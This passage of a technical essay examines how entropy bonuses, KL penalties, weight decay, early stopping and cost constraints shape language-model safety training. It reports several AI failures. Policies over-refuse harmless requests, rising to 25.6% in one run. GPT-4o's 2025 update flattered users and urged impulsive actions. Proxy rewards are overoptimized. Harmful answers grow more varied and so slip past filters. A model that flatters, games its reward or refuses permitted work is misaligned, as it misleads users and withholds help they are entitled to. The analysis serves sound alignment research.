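The last term is constant, so a policy that maximizes reward plus entropy also maximizes worst-case reward. With two actions and $c=1$, the adversary can lower the average reward of a 90/10 policy by 0.37 and that of a deterministic policy by 0.69, but it can't lower the average reward of a 50/50 policy.

This offers only limited protection against a flawed reward model, because the adversary in the proof can't lower any reward by more than $c\ln n$, or 1.1 points for three actions at $c=1$. In the earlier example, the reward model gave the plain, flattering and harmful answers 1, 2 and 3 points. If the harmful answer deserved −10, the error would be 13 points, far outside this range. With an entropy bonus of $c=1$ and no KL penalty, the best policy would give the harmful answer 67% of the time, compared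 with 4% under a KL penalty with β = 1.

Protection against changes in the environment is also conditional. Eysenbach and Levine's guarantee requires training on a more pessimistic version of the reward, and they found robustness only with fairly large entropy coefficients. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves more generally that, for any given set of rewards, some reward function makes a maximum-entropy policy robust to that set, but finding that function requires first solving the robust problem.

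If a designer wants this kind of robustness, the bonus is meant to fail the fading test. Reducing it to zero would remove the variety that lets the robot get around the obstacle, even if the score in the original environment improved.

### When every sampled answer is unsafe

An entropy bonus can also shape behavior that nobody meant it to affect. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, applied GRPO to harmful requests, with one reward for safe answers and another for unsafe ones. If the policy answers a request safely with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers contains both kinds with probability

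$$1-p^{G}-(1-p)^{G}.$$

With eight answers per group, 99% of groups have differing rewards at $p=0.5$, but only 8% do at $p=0.01$. In all other groups the rewards are equal, so GRPO computes an advantage of zero for every answer, whether the model always refuses the request or always fulfills it. In Chen and colleagues' preliminary runs, about half of the groups contained only unsafe answers.

Only the two regularizers still act on such a group. With λ_KL as the coefficient of the KL penalty to the reference model and λ_H as that of the entropy bonus, the remaining objective is

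$$J(\pi)=-\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-\lambda_H\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\pi(y).$$

Chen and colleagues assume that every answer within the policy's reach is unsafe and take the sums over those answers only. Collecting the terms gives

$$J(\pi)=-(\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}+\lambda_H)\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}+\lambda_H}.$$

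As in the derivation for the KL penalty alone, the sum is a KL divergence apart from a constant, this time to a rescaled version of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\alpha}$, so the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}.$$

With λ_KL = 0.01 and λ_H = 0.001, α is 0.01/0.011, or about 0.91, and the policy stays close to the reference model. In Chen and colleagues' runs, both coefficients were 1, so α was 0.5. If an engineer drops the KL penalty and keeps the bonus, α is 0 and all unsafe answers the policy can reach become equally likely.

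Suppose the reference model has three ways of complying with a harmful request:

| | Usual answer | Less common answer | Rare answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| α = 0.91 | 88% | 11% | 1.5% |
| α = 0.5 | 70% | 22% | 7% |
| α = 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The policy gives only unsafe answers in all four rows, but those answers become more varied, which Chen and colleagues call *unsafe diversification*. This variety makes them harder to catch. A filter that recognizes only the usual answer would miss 10% of the reference model's unsafe answers, 30% at α = 0.5 and two thirds at α = 0.

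The assumption that no safe answer is within reach matters a lot here. Say the reference model refuses a request 0.1% of the time and otherwise gives the same unsafe answer. At α = 0.5, the refusal rate rises to 3%, and the share of groups containing both kinds of answer rises from 0.8% to 22%. The bonus would then help in its usual way, by making the policy sample a better answer more often so that the reward can reinforce it. It does harm when the policy has many ways to comply and practically none to refuse.

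In the preliminary runs, the rate of unsafe answers to difficult requests stayed high while their *semantic entropy*, which measures variety in meaning rather than wording, rose throughout training. That fits the theory, but none of the published comparisons varies the entropy coefficient, and updates on other prompts might have caused some of the rise.

### Restoring a direction toward safety

Chen and colleagues' repair, which they named Beacon, has four parts:

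- It pairs the best answer in each group with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on, then trains only on the 75% of pairs with the largest gaps.
- For harmful requests, it also trains the model to imitate a safe reference answer, which works even when all the sampled answers are unsafe.
- It scores answers to harmful requests on safety alone, and answers to benign requests on safety, usefulness and honesty.
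- It adds a KL penalty, on benign prompts only, toward the model as it was before safety training, so that the model does not start refusing harmless requests.

The GRPO objective retains the ordinary KL penalty and the entropy bonus for both benign and harmful prompts. The extra penalty keeps the model closer to its old behavior on benign prompts, while the ordinary KL penalty still limits how far it can move on harmful ones.

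The team measured safety error as the average of four rates: harmful answers on three benchmarks, and refusals of harmless requests on a fourth.

| Average safety error | Before training | Plain GRPO | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6% | 24.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6% | 15.5% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.7% | 24.7% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.1% | 16.1% | 6.3% |

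Plain GRPO increased harmful answers overall only in Qwen3-4B. The increase came entirely from the StrongREJECT benchmark, where harmful answers rose from 8.3% to 32.0%; the model improved on the other two harm benchmarks. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, plain GRPO reduced harmful answers but raised refusals of harmless requests from 0.4% to 25.6%. With Beacon, refusals of harmless requests stayed at 0.4%.

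Much of Beacon's improvement probably comes from the safe reference answers, which are generated with ThinkSafe, an earlier method based on supervised fine-tuning. ThinkSafe by itself brought Qwen3-4B's error down to 5.1%. Three methods that address zero advantages in other ways did no better than plain GRPO on Qwen3-8B.

Removing the benign-only penalty from the full method raised Qwen3-8B's refusal rate on harmless requests from 1.2% to 6.6%. The safety errors in the same comparison are less trustworthy. One run has an average of 2.36% even though it refused 14.4% of harmless requests, and that rate alone would add 3.6 points to an average of four rates.

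Beacon kept the entropy bonus, so its results suggest that the bonus is tolerable when something else steers the policy toward safe answers. They don't show whether removing the bonus would have helped plain GRPO.

### When an entropy bonus is a stabilizer

An entropy bonus is a stabilizer when the reward separates good answers from bad ones and the team wants variety only during the search. Mathematics training often meets these conditions. When both hold, the team should be able to let the bonus fade or switch to asymmetric clipping without changing any behavior people care about. Jin and colleagues' coding results are a reason to check this on tasks outside the training data.

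The entropy bonus is value-laden when the designer wants the trained policy to remain random, whether for robustness or to represent minority views. Lowering the coefficient to gain a few points on a benchmark then gives up some of the randomness the designer wanted.

An entropy bonus can also become a dual-role term by accident when answers earn equal rewards but differ in ways that matter, because it pushes their probabilities toward equality. A KL penalty limits this effect and makes fading the bonus effective. With λ_KL at 0.01, cutting λ_H from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises α from 0.91 to 0.99. Without the penalty, α is zero for any positive λ_H, so a smaller bonus only slows the drift toward equal probabilities.

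The Skywork recipe has an entropy bonus and no KL penalty. That is reasonable for mathematics, where it hardly matters which wrong answer the model gives. If a team reused the recipe on a mixture of mathematics and harmful requests, the entropy target of 0.2 would offer little protection, because the rule responds to the average entropy of the whole batch. Confident answers to the mathematics questions could keep that average below the target, and the bonus would continue to spread out the unsafe answers.

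## Weight decay and early stopping

KL penalties and entropy bonuses are formulas about the probabilities of answers, so they affect which answers a model gives. Weight decay instead shrinks the network's weights, and early stopping ends the run before the optimizer has finished. Both are often ordinary engineering, but the point that the weights decay toward and the measurement a team uses to decide when to stop can change how safe the finished model is.

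### Decay toward zero

AdamW, the usual optimizer for large language models, changes the weights θ in two ways at each step. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}}-\eta\,w\,\theta_t ,$$

where η is the learning rate, $\hat m_t$ a running average of the gradient and $\hat v_t$ a running average of its square. The last term is weight decay with strength $w$. It multiplies every weight by 1 − ηw, whatever the gradient is.

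Because η multiplies $w$, the same decay setting can matter a lot in pretraining and hardly at all in alignment training. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters for about 19,000 steps, with a peak learning rate of 0.0002. At the common default of $w=0.1$, decay alone would shrink the starting weights by about a fifth over that run. Reinforcement learning often uses a learning rate near 0.000001, as in He and colleagues' PPO baseline. At that rate, 1,000 steps with $w=0.1$ shrink the weights by 0.01%, so switching ordinary weight decay on or off at this stage probably changes very little.

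In older training setups, which passed over the same data many times, weight decay mainly kept networks from memorizing their training examples. Large-scale pretraining usually passes over the data once, and Han and colleagues say decay there mainly keeps optimization stable and helps it converge. It does this partly by changing the size of each update relative to the weights. Many layers feed into a normalization step that cancels the scale of their output, so halving such a layer's weights barely changes what the network computes, but it doubles the relative size of a given update.

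Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, isolated this effect with Muon, an optimizer that keeps the size of its updates roughly constant. They applied decay to a 1.4-billion-parameter model for the first 44% of training and then turned it off. At that point the model's loss was 0.26 nats per token higher than that of a model trained without decay. It caught up 73% of the way through training and finished 0.0275 nats lower. Its weights were still only about 60–66% as large as the other model's at the end, so later updates had continued to change them by a larger proportion.

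They then tested whether the relative step sizes could explain the gain. In a smaller model, they held the size of the weights fixed and imposed the step sizes recorded in a run with early decay. This improved the final loss by about 0.022 nats, compared with 0.017 for decay. A quite different mechanism could therefore replace weight decay and reach a similar loss, as one would expect of a stabilizer, though the comparison covers only loss. A removal test can also mislead, since an engineer who compared the two 1.4-billion-parameter models when decay ended would have concluded that decay was harmful.

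### Easier fine-tuning later

Weight decay in pretraining can still affect alignment, because it changes how well the model learns afterward. Han and colleagues pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Later reasoning performance was best with a weight decay of 1.0, ten times the default, for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and with 0.3 for a model trained on 140.

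The 140-token model shows why a team could easily miss this:

| Weight decay in pretraining | Loss after pretraining | Reasoning after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.609 | Lowest of the three |
| 0.3 | 2.621 | Highest of the three |
| 1.0 | 2.706 | Better than at 0.1 |

A team that chose by pretraining loss would pick 0.1 and get the model that learned least from fine-tuning.

One of the twelve tasks was safety training. Han and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 300 to 2,000 safety examples, then used a harmfulness model to score the models' answers to 100 harmful prompts. They count this task among those where stronger weight decay in pretraining helped. It probably helped for the same reasons as in the other tasks. Models pretrained with more decay had internal representations that a simple classifier could separate more easily, and they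 overfit the pretraining data less. Han and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations, but the effect of decay on fine-tuning is causal because they varied only the decay.

It makes sense that weight decay reduces overfitting, since it shrinks the contribution of every past update along with the weights. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) finds that weight decay helps models forget old training examples. But a model that learns safe behavior more easily might also lose it more easily. Han and colleagues found that models that adapted better sometimes kept less of their earlier ability. They measured this with commonsense questions, so it is unclear whether safety training is also easier to undo in such models.

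Pretraining weight decay is still not a value-laden constraint, since preferring a coefficient of 0.3 over 0.1 doesn't require a view about harm. But its effects mean that a safety fine-tuning recipe tested on one pretrained model may not work equally well on another with the same pretraining loss.

### Drift in frozen embeddings

Weight decay can also damage weights that an engineer believes are not changing. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) adapted an NVIDIA model to eight Indian languages by adding 32,000 tokens to its vocabulary of 131,072. Each token has a row of numbers in the model's input matrix and another in its output matrix. To train only the new rows at first, the team froze everything else by setting its gradients to zero.

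AdamW still applies weight decay when the gradient is zero, so the supposedly frozen rows drifted by about 4% over 8,000 iterations. An average learning rate of 0.00005, half the peak in this run, and a weight decay coefficient of 0.1 would shrink the rows by 3.9% over that many iterations.

The original model scored 79.0% on HellaSwag, a commonsense test where guessing scores 25%. Adding the new rows lowered this to 71.5%, and the run with the leak scored 34.0%. Raj and colleagues explain that tokens compete for probability, so changing thousands of output rows alters the probabilities of all the other tokens. Shrinking the old rows by a few percent while the new ones keep learning could change which tokens are most likely.

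The leak may not explain the whole collapse. A warmup that used only Indian-language text reached 50.0%, and the score returned to 79.0% only with a mixture that was 10% English. To prevent the leak, the team now copies the old rows before each step, restores them afterward and checks that they match bit for bit.

Someone who freezes part of a model to protect its safety training could run into the same problem. The drift would be tiny at the learning rates used in reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning and continued pretraining often use much higher rates.

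### Decay toward the starting weights

Decay doesn't have to pull toward zero. *Anchored weight decay* pulls toward the weights $\theta_0$ that the run started from:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\,g_t-\eta\,w\,(\theta_t-\theta_0),$$

where $g_t$ is the direction that training would otherwise take. The anchor resembles a KL penalty to the reference model, except that it penalizes differences in weights whether or not they change any answers.

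Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, used this term to make VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model, safer. They trained it with *evolution strategies*, a method that needs no gradients. At each iteration they made 30 copies of the model, added random noise to each copy's weights, scored the copies, and moved the model toward the noise in those that scored best. Claude Opus 4.8 provided the reward by grading responses to 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests, favoring refusals of the harmful ones and helpful answers to the harmless ones. During training, the team used a system prompt that reminded the model to be safe, and they removed it for testing.

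Two runs differed only in the anchor, with $w=0$ in one and $w=10$ in the other. The team then sampled eight responses to each of 200 other harmful prompts:

| | Unsafe responses | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| Trained without the anchor | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| Trained with the anchor | 9.9% | 92.5% |

The 3.8-point gap between the two trained models has a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.1. That interval accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs, because the team trained each version with only one random seed. An earlier pair of runs, about 100 iterations long, showed no effect on the test prompts with or without the anchor. Opus also judged the test, so both models may have learned to produce responses that this particular judge rates highly. The result is good evidence that one trained model is safer than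 the other by Opus's standard, but only suggestive evidence that anchoring generally has this effect.

The anchor pulled the model toward weights that gave unsafe responses 15.4% of the time, yet the model ended up with a lower unsafe response rate than the one trained without an anchor. This seems odd at first, because if the anchor simply preserved the starting model's behavior, it should have slowed the improvement.

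Latif and colleagues suggest that the anchor limits random movement. In a simplified version of their training, every update consists of a steady part $b$ plus independent noise. With $q=1-\eta w$, the average movement after $T$ updates is

$$\frac{1-q^T}{w}\,b\ \text{ with the anchor, and }\ \eta\,T\,b\ \text{ without it.}$$

For Latif and colleagues' settings (η = 0.0005 and $T=150$, the iteration at which they picked both models), the anchor reduces the steady movement by about 30% and the typical random movement by about 28%. So in this model the anchor reduces both kinds of movement by similar proportions, without making the overall direction any more accurate. That could still help if random changes do damage in proportion to the square of their size, since the square falls by nearly half. They also propose that anchoring preserves the internal features involved in refusing, but they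 did not test this.

Evolution strategies probably need an anchor more than most methods do. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that they moved a model's weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO did in the same number of steps. Anchoring a GRPO run probably won't help as much.

The experiment shows that the removal test can mislead. Removing the anchor raised the rate of unsafe responses by more than a third, but that doesn't prove the anchor expresses a judgment about safety. The judgment was in the reward, which graded refusals, and the anchor seems to have helped the optimizer learn from it. The anchor limits how far the weights move, whether the change would make the model better or worse. If the reward had favored compliance with harmful requests, the same anchor might well have helped produce a more dangerous model.

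Classifying the anchor would require replacing it with another stabilizer, such as a larger number of noisy copies or earlier stopping, and checking whether the unsafe rate still falls to about 10%. In the simplified model, a run without the anchor covers the same steady distance in about 106 iterations, so its checkpoint from iteration 100 would be a natural choice for testing early stopping.

### Early stopping as a penalty

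The link between stopping and anchoring is general. Take a single weight that starts at $\theta_0$, and suppose the training loss is

$$\tfrac{h}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^2 ,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the best value and the curvature $h$ measures how much the loss depends on this weight. Each step of gradient descent closes a fraction η$h$ of the remaining distance. After $T$ steps, the weight has covered

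$$1-(1-\eta h)^T\approx 1-e^{-\eta hT}$$

of the way to $\theta^*$. Now train to convergence instead, with an added penalty of $\tfrac{w}{2}(\theta-\theta_0)^2$, known as *L2 regularization*. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the weight covers a fraction $h/(h+w)$. For small $h$ the two fractions are about η$hT$ and $h/w$, which agree when

$$w=\frac{1}{\eta T}.$$

For example, let $\eta T = 10$, so the matching penalty has $w=0.1$. A weight that hardly affects the loss, with $h=0.01$, covers 9.5% of the distance under early stopping and 9.1% under the penalty. A weight with $h=1$ covers over 99.99% under early stopping but only 91% under the penalty. Both methods leave unimportant weights near their starting values, but the penalty also reduces how far the important ones move.

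For a network trained from scratch, the starting weights are close to zero, so early stopping acts much like ordinary weight decay. Alignment training starts from a pretrained model, so early stopping keeps the weights near their pretrained values, while ordinary decay pulls them toward zero. The two methods therefore differ at this stage, although textbooks often present them as near equivalents. The relation $w=1/(\eta T)$ is the weight-space counterpart of the result that running natural policy gradient for time $t$ matches a KL penalty with β = 1/t.

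### Overoptimization curves

There is a stronger reason to stop early when the reward is a proxy. The proxy reward can keep rising after the true reward has started to fall, which researchers call *overoptimization*. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) charted this by replacing people with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as the true reward. They used the gold model to label comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimized policies against the smaller models.

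They plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the policy to the initial model. For PPO without a KL penalty, the curve that fit best was

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy reward model. For *best-of-n sampling*, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, it was

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d).$$

Both curves rise, peak and fall. Setting the derivative of the PPO curve to zero puts the peak at $\ln d = a/b-1$. The peak is fairly flat. A run gets 95% of the possible gain if it stops at half the ideal KL divergence, and 92% if it stops at twice the ideal. At four times the ideal it gets 61%, and at about 7.4 times the policy is no better than the initial model. A team can therefore get a good average score without stopping exactly at the peak, though an average can hide a rise in rare harmful answers.

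Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave higher peaks. A larger policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one, contrary to the worry that more capable policies would exploit the proxy sooner. PPO also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method can't be applied to the other.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same problem in methods such as DPO, even though they train no separate reward model. The PPO curve also fits these methods well, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

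Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If all the answers in the data are relevant to the prompt and their true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2M)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence and $M$ the number of comparisons. The second limit has a simple explanation: $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $2M$ random draws lies only about $\sqrt{2\ln 2M}$ standard deviations above the mean. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the useful KL divergence from 7.1 to 13.3 nats and the maximum gain by 37%. A team that collects 500 times as much data can therefore justify about twice the KL budget, but not 500 times.

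In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the highest gold score grew roughly as the square root of ln $M$. With the smallest proxy model, a plain logarithm fit about as well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy, so their budget is a starting point for a real training run but has not yet been tested as a stopping rule.

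### Does a KL penalty do the same job?

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths. The gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from the initial model, so runs with and without a penalty scored equally well at the same divergence. They described the penalty's effect as "akin to early stopping."

The proxy reward, however, was higher with the penalty, so a team that watched only the proxy would have preferred that run for no real gain. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes that if the proxy rewards differ, the policies must differ too, even though the gold scores match. Stopping early and penalizing KL divergence can therefore produce models with the same average score that behave differently on particular prompts. Gao and colleagues add that their result may be sensitive to hyperparameters, so even the gold scores may not match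 under another training recipe.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Plotting any of these curves requires the true reward, which a team doesn't have. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a team can stop training in time if it knows only roughly how wrong the proxy is.

They first measured how common the problem is in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states, where an algorithm can compute optimal policies. They drew pairs of true and proxy rewards at random and increased the optimization pressure by weakening an entropy bonus. In 19.3% of experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. That rate depends on how they drew the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how common the problem is in language models.

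Their explanation is geometric. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and expected reward changes linearly across it. Optimization first moves straight in the direction that increases the proxy fastest. When it reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face. The new direction still increases the proxy but may decrease the true reward.

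Suppose the directions of the true and proxy rewards differ by at most an angle θ, and training is currently moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. Its angle to the true reward's direction is then at most φ + θ, so the true reward must be increasing as long as that sum is below 90°. This suggests stopping when φ reaches 90° − θ. If θ is 30°, for example, training can safely continue until it is moving at 60° to the proxy's direction.

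Karwowski and colleagues' rule prevented the decline in every test, but it gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average because it guards against the worst true reward within the permitted angle, θ. The guarantee also depends on someone choosing θ. A larger θ gives up more reward, but the true reward may fall outside a θ that is too small. This is another case of inductive risk, because the right choice depends on how bad it would be to train for too long. For a language model, nobody can compute the angles exactly or check the bound directly.

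### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers save checkpoints during training, score each one on some measure and keep the one that does best. If they stop because the loss has become unstable, they are using early stopping as a stabilizer. When several stable checkpoints behave differently, the developers' choice of measure determines which behavior users get.

Suppose that between two checkpoints the share of answers that get a thumbs-up from users rises from 70% to 74%, while the share that encourages a user's dangerous plan rises from 2% to 6%. The training curves may show no problem, and the team will keep the later checkpoint if it chooses by user ratings but the earlier one if it chooses by safety tests.

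The safest version of a model isn't always the last. Latif and colleagues tested the published stages of OLMo 3, an open family of language models, on two sets of harmful prompts. For the ordinary, non-reasoning version, the rates of unsafe answers were:

| | Before post-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After the final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 35.4% | 4.8% | 9.8% |
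| SORRY-Bench | 39.0% | 3.0% | 3.9% |

A second test of the supervised model gave 5.4% and 3.9%, so the difference on SORRY-Bench could be noise, but the difference on AILuminate is probably too large to be. Because the stages had different training objectives, we can't attribute the increase to longer training alone. A developer still has to choose which stage's model to release, since the later stages presumably add abilities that users want.

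Even a choice between two measures of language ability can affect whom a model serves. Raj and colleagues compared four learning rates for teaching their model Indian languages. A rate of 0.0001 gave the best predictions on validation text, which was about 90% Indian-language, but 0.00001 preserved English ability best. They chose the lower rate to keep the model's English, a reasonable decision based on what they wanted from the model rather than on which run was more stable.

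OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows what can go wrong when user approval counts for too much. OpenAI released the update in ChatGPT on April 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." OpenAI trains with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which record how someone feels about an answer right after reading it. A person may well approve of an answer that encourages a bad decision, but could rate it very differently a month later.

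The failure involved more than stopping at the wrong time, because the feedback influenced how OpenAI trained the update. But releasing an update also means choosing one checkpoint over its predecessor. Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had gone through five major updates since its launch, each of which involved such a choice. OpenAI also chose between checkpoints when it gave users an earlier version of the model while it worked on the problem.

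Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI concluded behavior and personality problems need the same testing as other safety risks. If such tests can block a release, a developer may choose an older checkpoint over one with better ratings because the newer one flatters people too much. Someone then has to decide how much flattery is too much, which they can't determine from validation loss.

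## Writing a value as an explicit constraint

Once a team decides how much harm or flattery is too much, it can write that decision into the training objective as a limit. A value that enters only through β or a stopping time is easy to change by accident, because engineers adjust those settings for other reasons. An explicit limit has its own number, so an engineer who changes it is more likely to know its purpose.

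### Constrained decision processes

Reinforcement learning usually assumes a *Markov decision process*, in which an agent moves through a series of states, chooses an action in each one and collects rewards. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost function and a limit $d$ on the expected total cost:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d .$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected total reward and $J_C$ is the expected total cost. A policy that stays within the cost limit $d$ is *feasible*, and the agent looks for the feasible policy with the highest expected reward. It gains nothing by lowering the cost further below $d$.

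For a language model that gives one answer per prompt, the cost $C$ can be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. $J_C$ is then the share of harmful answers, and $d=0.01$ limits that share to 1%. Training usually keeps the KL penalty to the reference model alongside this limit, as in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

### The Lagrangian method

Gradient methods are good at maximizing a score but have no built-in way to respect a limit. The Lagrangian method therefore turns the limit into a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier, which cannot be negative:

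$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),$$

where $J$ is the reward minus the KL penalty. Training looks for the policy that maximizes $L$ and the price that minimizes it. If the policy breaks the limit, raising λ can make $L$ as low as one likes, so no such policy can be the solution. If the cost is below the limit, $L$ is lowest at λ = 0 and the price disappears.

In practice, two updates alternate:

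1. The policy trains for a while on the reward $r-\lambda C$, with λ held fixed.
2. The algorithm estimates $J_C$ from sampled answers and replaces λ with $\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big)$, where η is a step size.

In the earlier example of plain, flattering and harmful answers, the best policy at β = 0.5 gave harmful answers 13.6% of the time. A team that caps this share at 1% can start with λ = 0. If η = 5 and the policy adapts fully between updates, the first update raises λ to 0.63 and the harmful share falls to 4.3%. The second raises λ to 0.79 and the share falls to 3.1%.

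We can also calculate where this ends. For a given λ, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{(r-\lambda C)/\beta}$. Without a price, the three weights are 0.60e² = 4.43, 0.39e⁴ = 21.29 and 0.01e⁶ = 4.03. The harmful answer's share is 1% when its weight is one ninety-ninth of the other two combined, or 0.26. That requires

$$\lambda=0.5\,\ln\frac{4.03}{0.26}\approx 1.37 .$$

| Limit on harmful answers | λ | Plain | Flattering | Harmful |
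|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.9% | 71.5% | 13.6% |
| 1% | 1.37 | 17.1% | 81.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 2.53 | 17.2% | 82.7% | 0.1% |

If an engineer now lowers β to 0.1, λ settles at 1.09 and the harmful share stays at 1%. Without the limit, the same change would have raised the harmful share to 99.8%. With the limit, however, the flattering share rises to 99%, because the cost function does not cover flattery.

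### A limit compared with a fixed penalty

A team could skip the second update and leave λ at 1.37 permanently. The policy would be the same as long as nothing else changed. But if a new version of the reward model scored the harmful answer 4 instead of 3, the harmful share would rise to 7% under the fixed penalty. It would be 36% at a score of 5 and 80% at 6, and would approach 100% as the score rose further. With the limit in place, λ rises by one point for each extra point of reward, and the share stays at 1%.

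A fixed penalty is better when designers want to allow that exchange. For example, a valuable enough answer may be worth almost any extra length, but few people would say it is worth including instructions for a crime.

Fixed penalties are also hard to set. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle but penalized it for leaving a narrower safe area. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot kept leaving the safe area and accumulated very large penalties. With a coefficient of 5, it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward.

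### A cost limit and a trust region in one algorithm

Achiam and colleagues' own algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), has a value-laden constraint and a stabilizer side by side. From the current policy $\pi_k$, it chooses the next one by solving

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[A]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[A_C]\le d\quad\text{and}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta .$$

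The cost advantage $A_C$ is how much more an action costs than expected. The left side of the first condition estimates the new policy's cost from data the old policy generated. The second condition is a trust region, which is meant to keep learning stable, according to *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

The cost limit $d$ and the trust-region size δ are both upper limits in the same optimization problem. Doubling δ lets the policy take larger steps toward the same goal, whereas doubling $d$ lets the trained robot spend twice as long in the danger zone. Another limit on step size could replace the trust region, but no stabilizer could replace the cost limit.

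The trust region does affect how well the cost limit holds during training, because the cost estimate gets worse as the new policy moves away from the old one. Achiam and colleagues proved that after an update

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. Cutting δ to a quarter halves the possible overshoot. The bound is very loose, though. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it allows an overshoot of 1,400 times ε. So the team added a safety margin by also charging the robot for the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state. For a physical robot, which can hurt someone while it is still learning, δ is therefore not a purely technical setting.

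CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all the tested environments. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end of training but exceeded it earlier. The four-legged robot's cost stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run. The cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept simpler robots safe but could greatly reduce their reward.

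A KL limit can also enforce part of a value if it is measured against a fixed policy. In *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained robots entirely from recorded data, with one limit on cost and another on divergence from the policy that produced the recordings. The second limit prevents errors on actions that the data don't cover. It also bounds the new policy's cost by the recorded policy's cost plus an allowance that grows with the divergence, so it is a dual-role term. Guo and colleagues interpret this bound as a guarantee that the new policy is at least as safe as the recorded one, but with a discount factor of 0.99 and a divergence of 0.01 nats, the allowance exceeds the highest total cost any policy could incur.

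### Stabilizing the multiplier

The Lagrangian method tends to overshoot because λ keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit. By the time the cost comes down, λ is too high, so the policy becomes overcautious, λ falls too far, and the cycle repeats. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized this as a familiar problem in control engineering. The usual update makes λ proportional to the sum of all past violations, which engineers call integral control. They added two terms, so that with $g=J_C-d$ as the violation,

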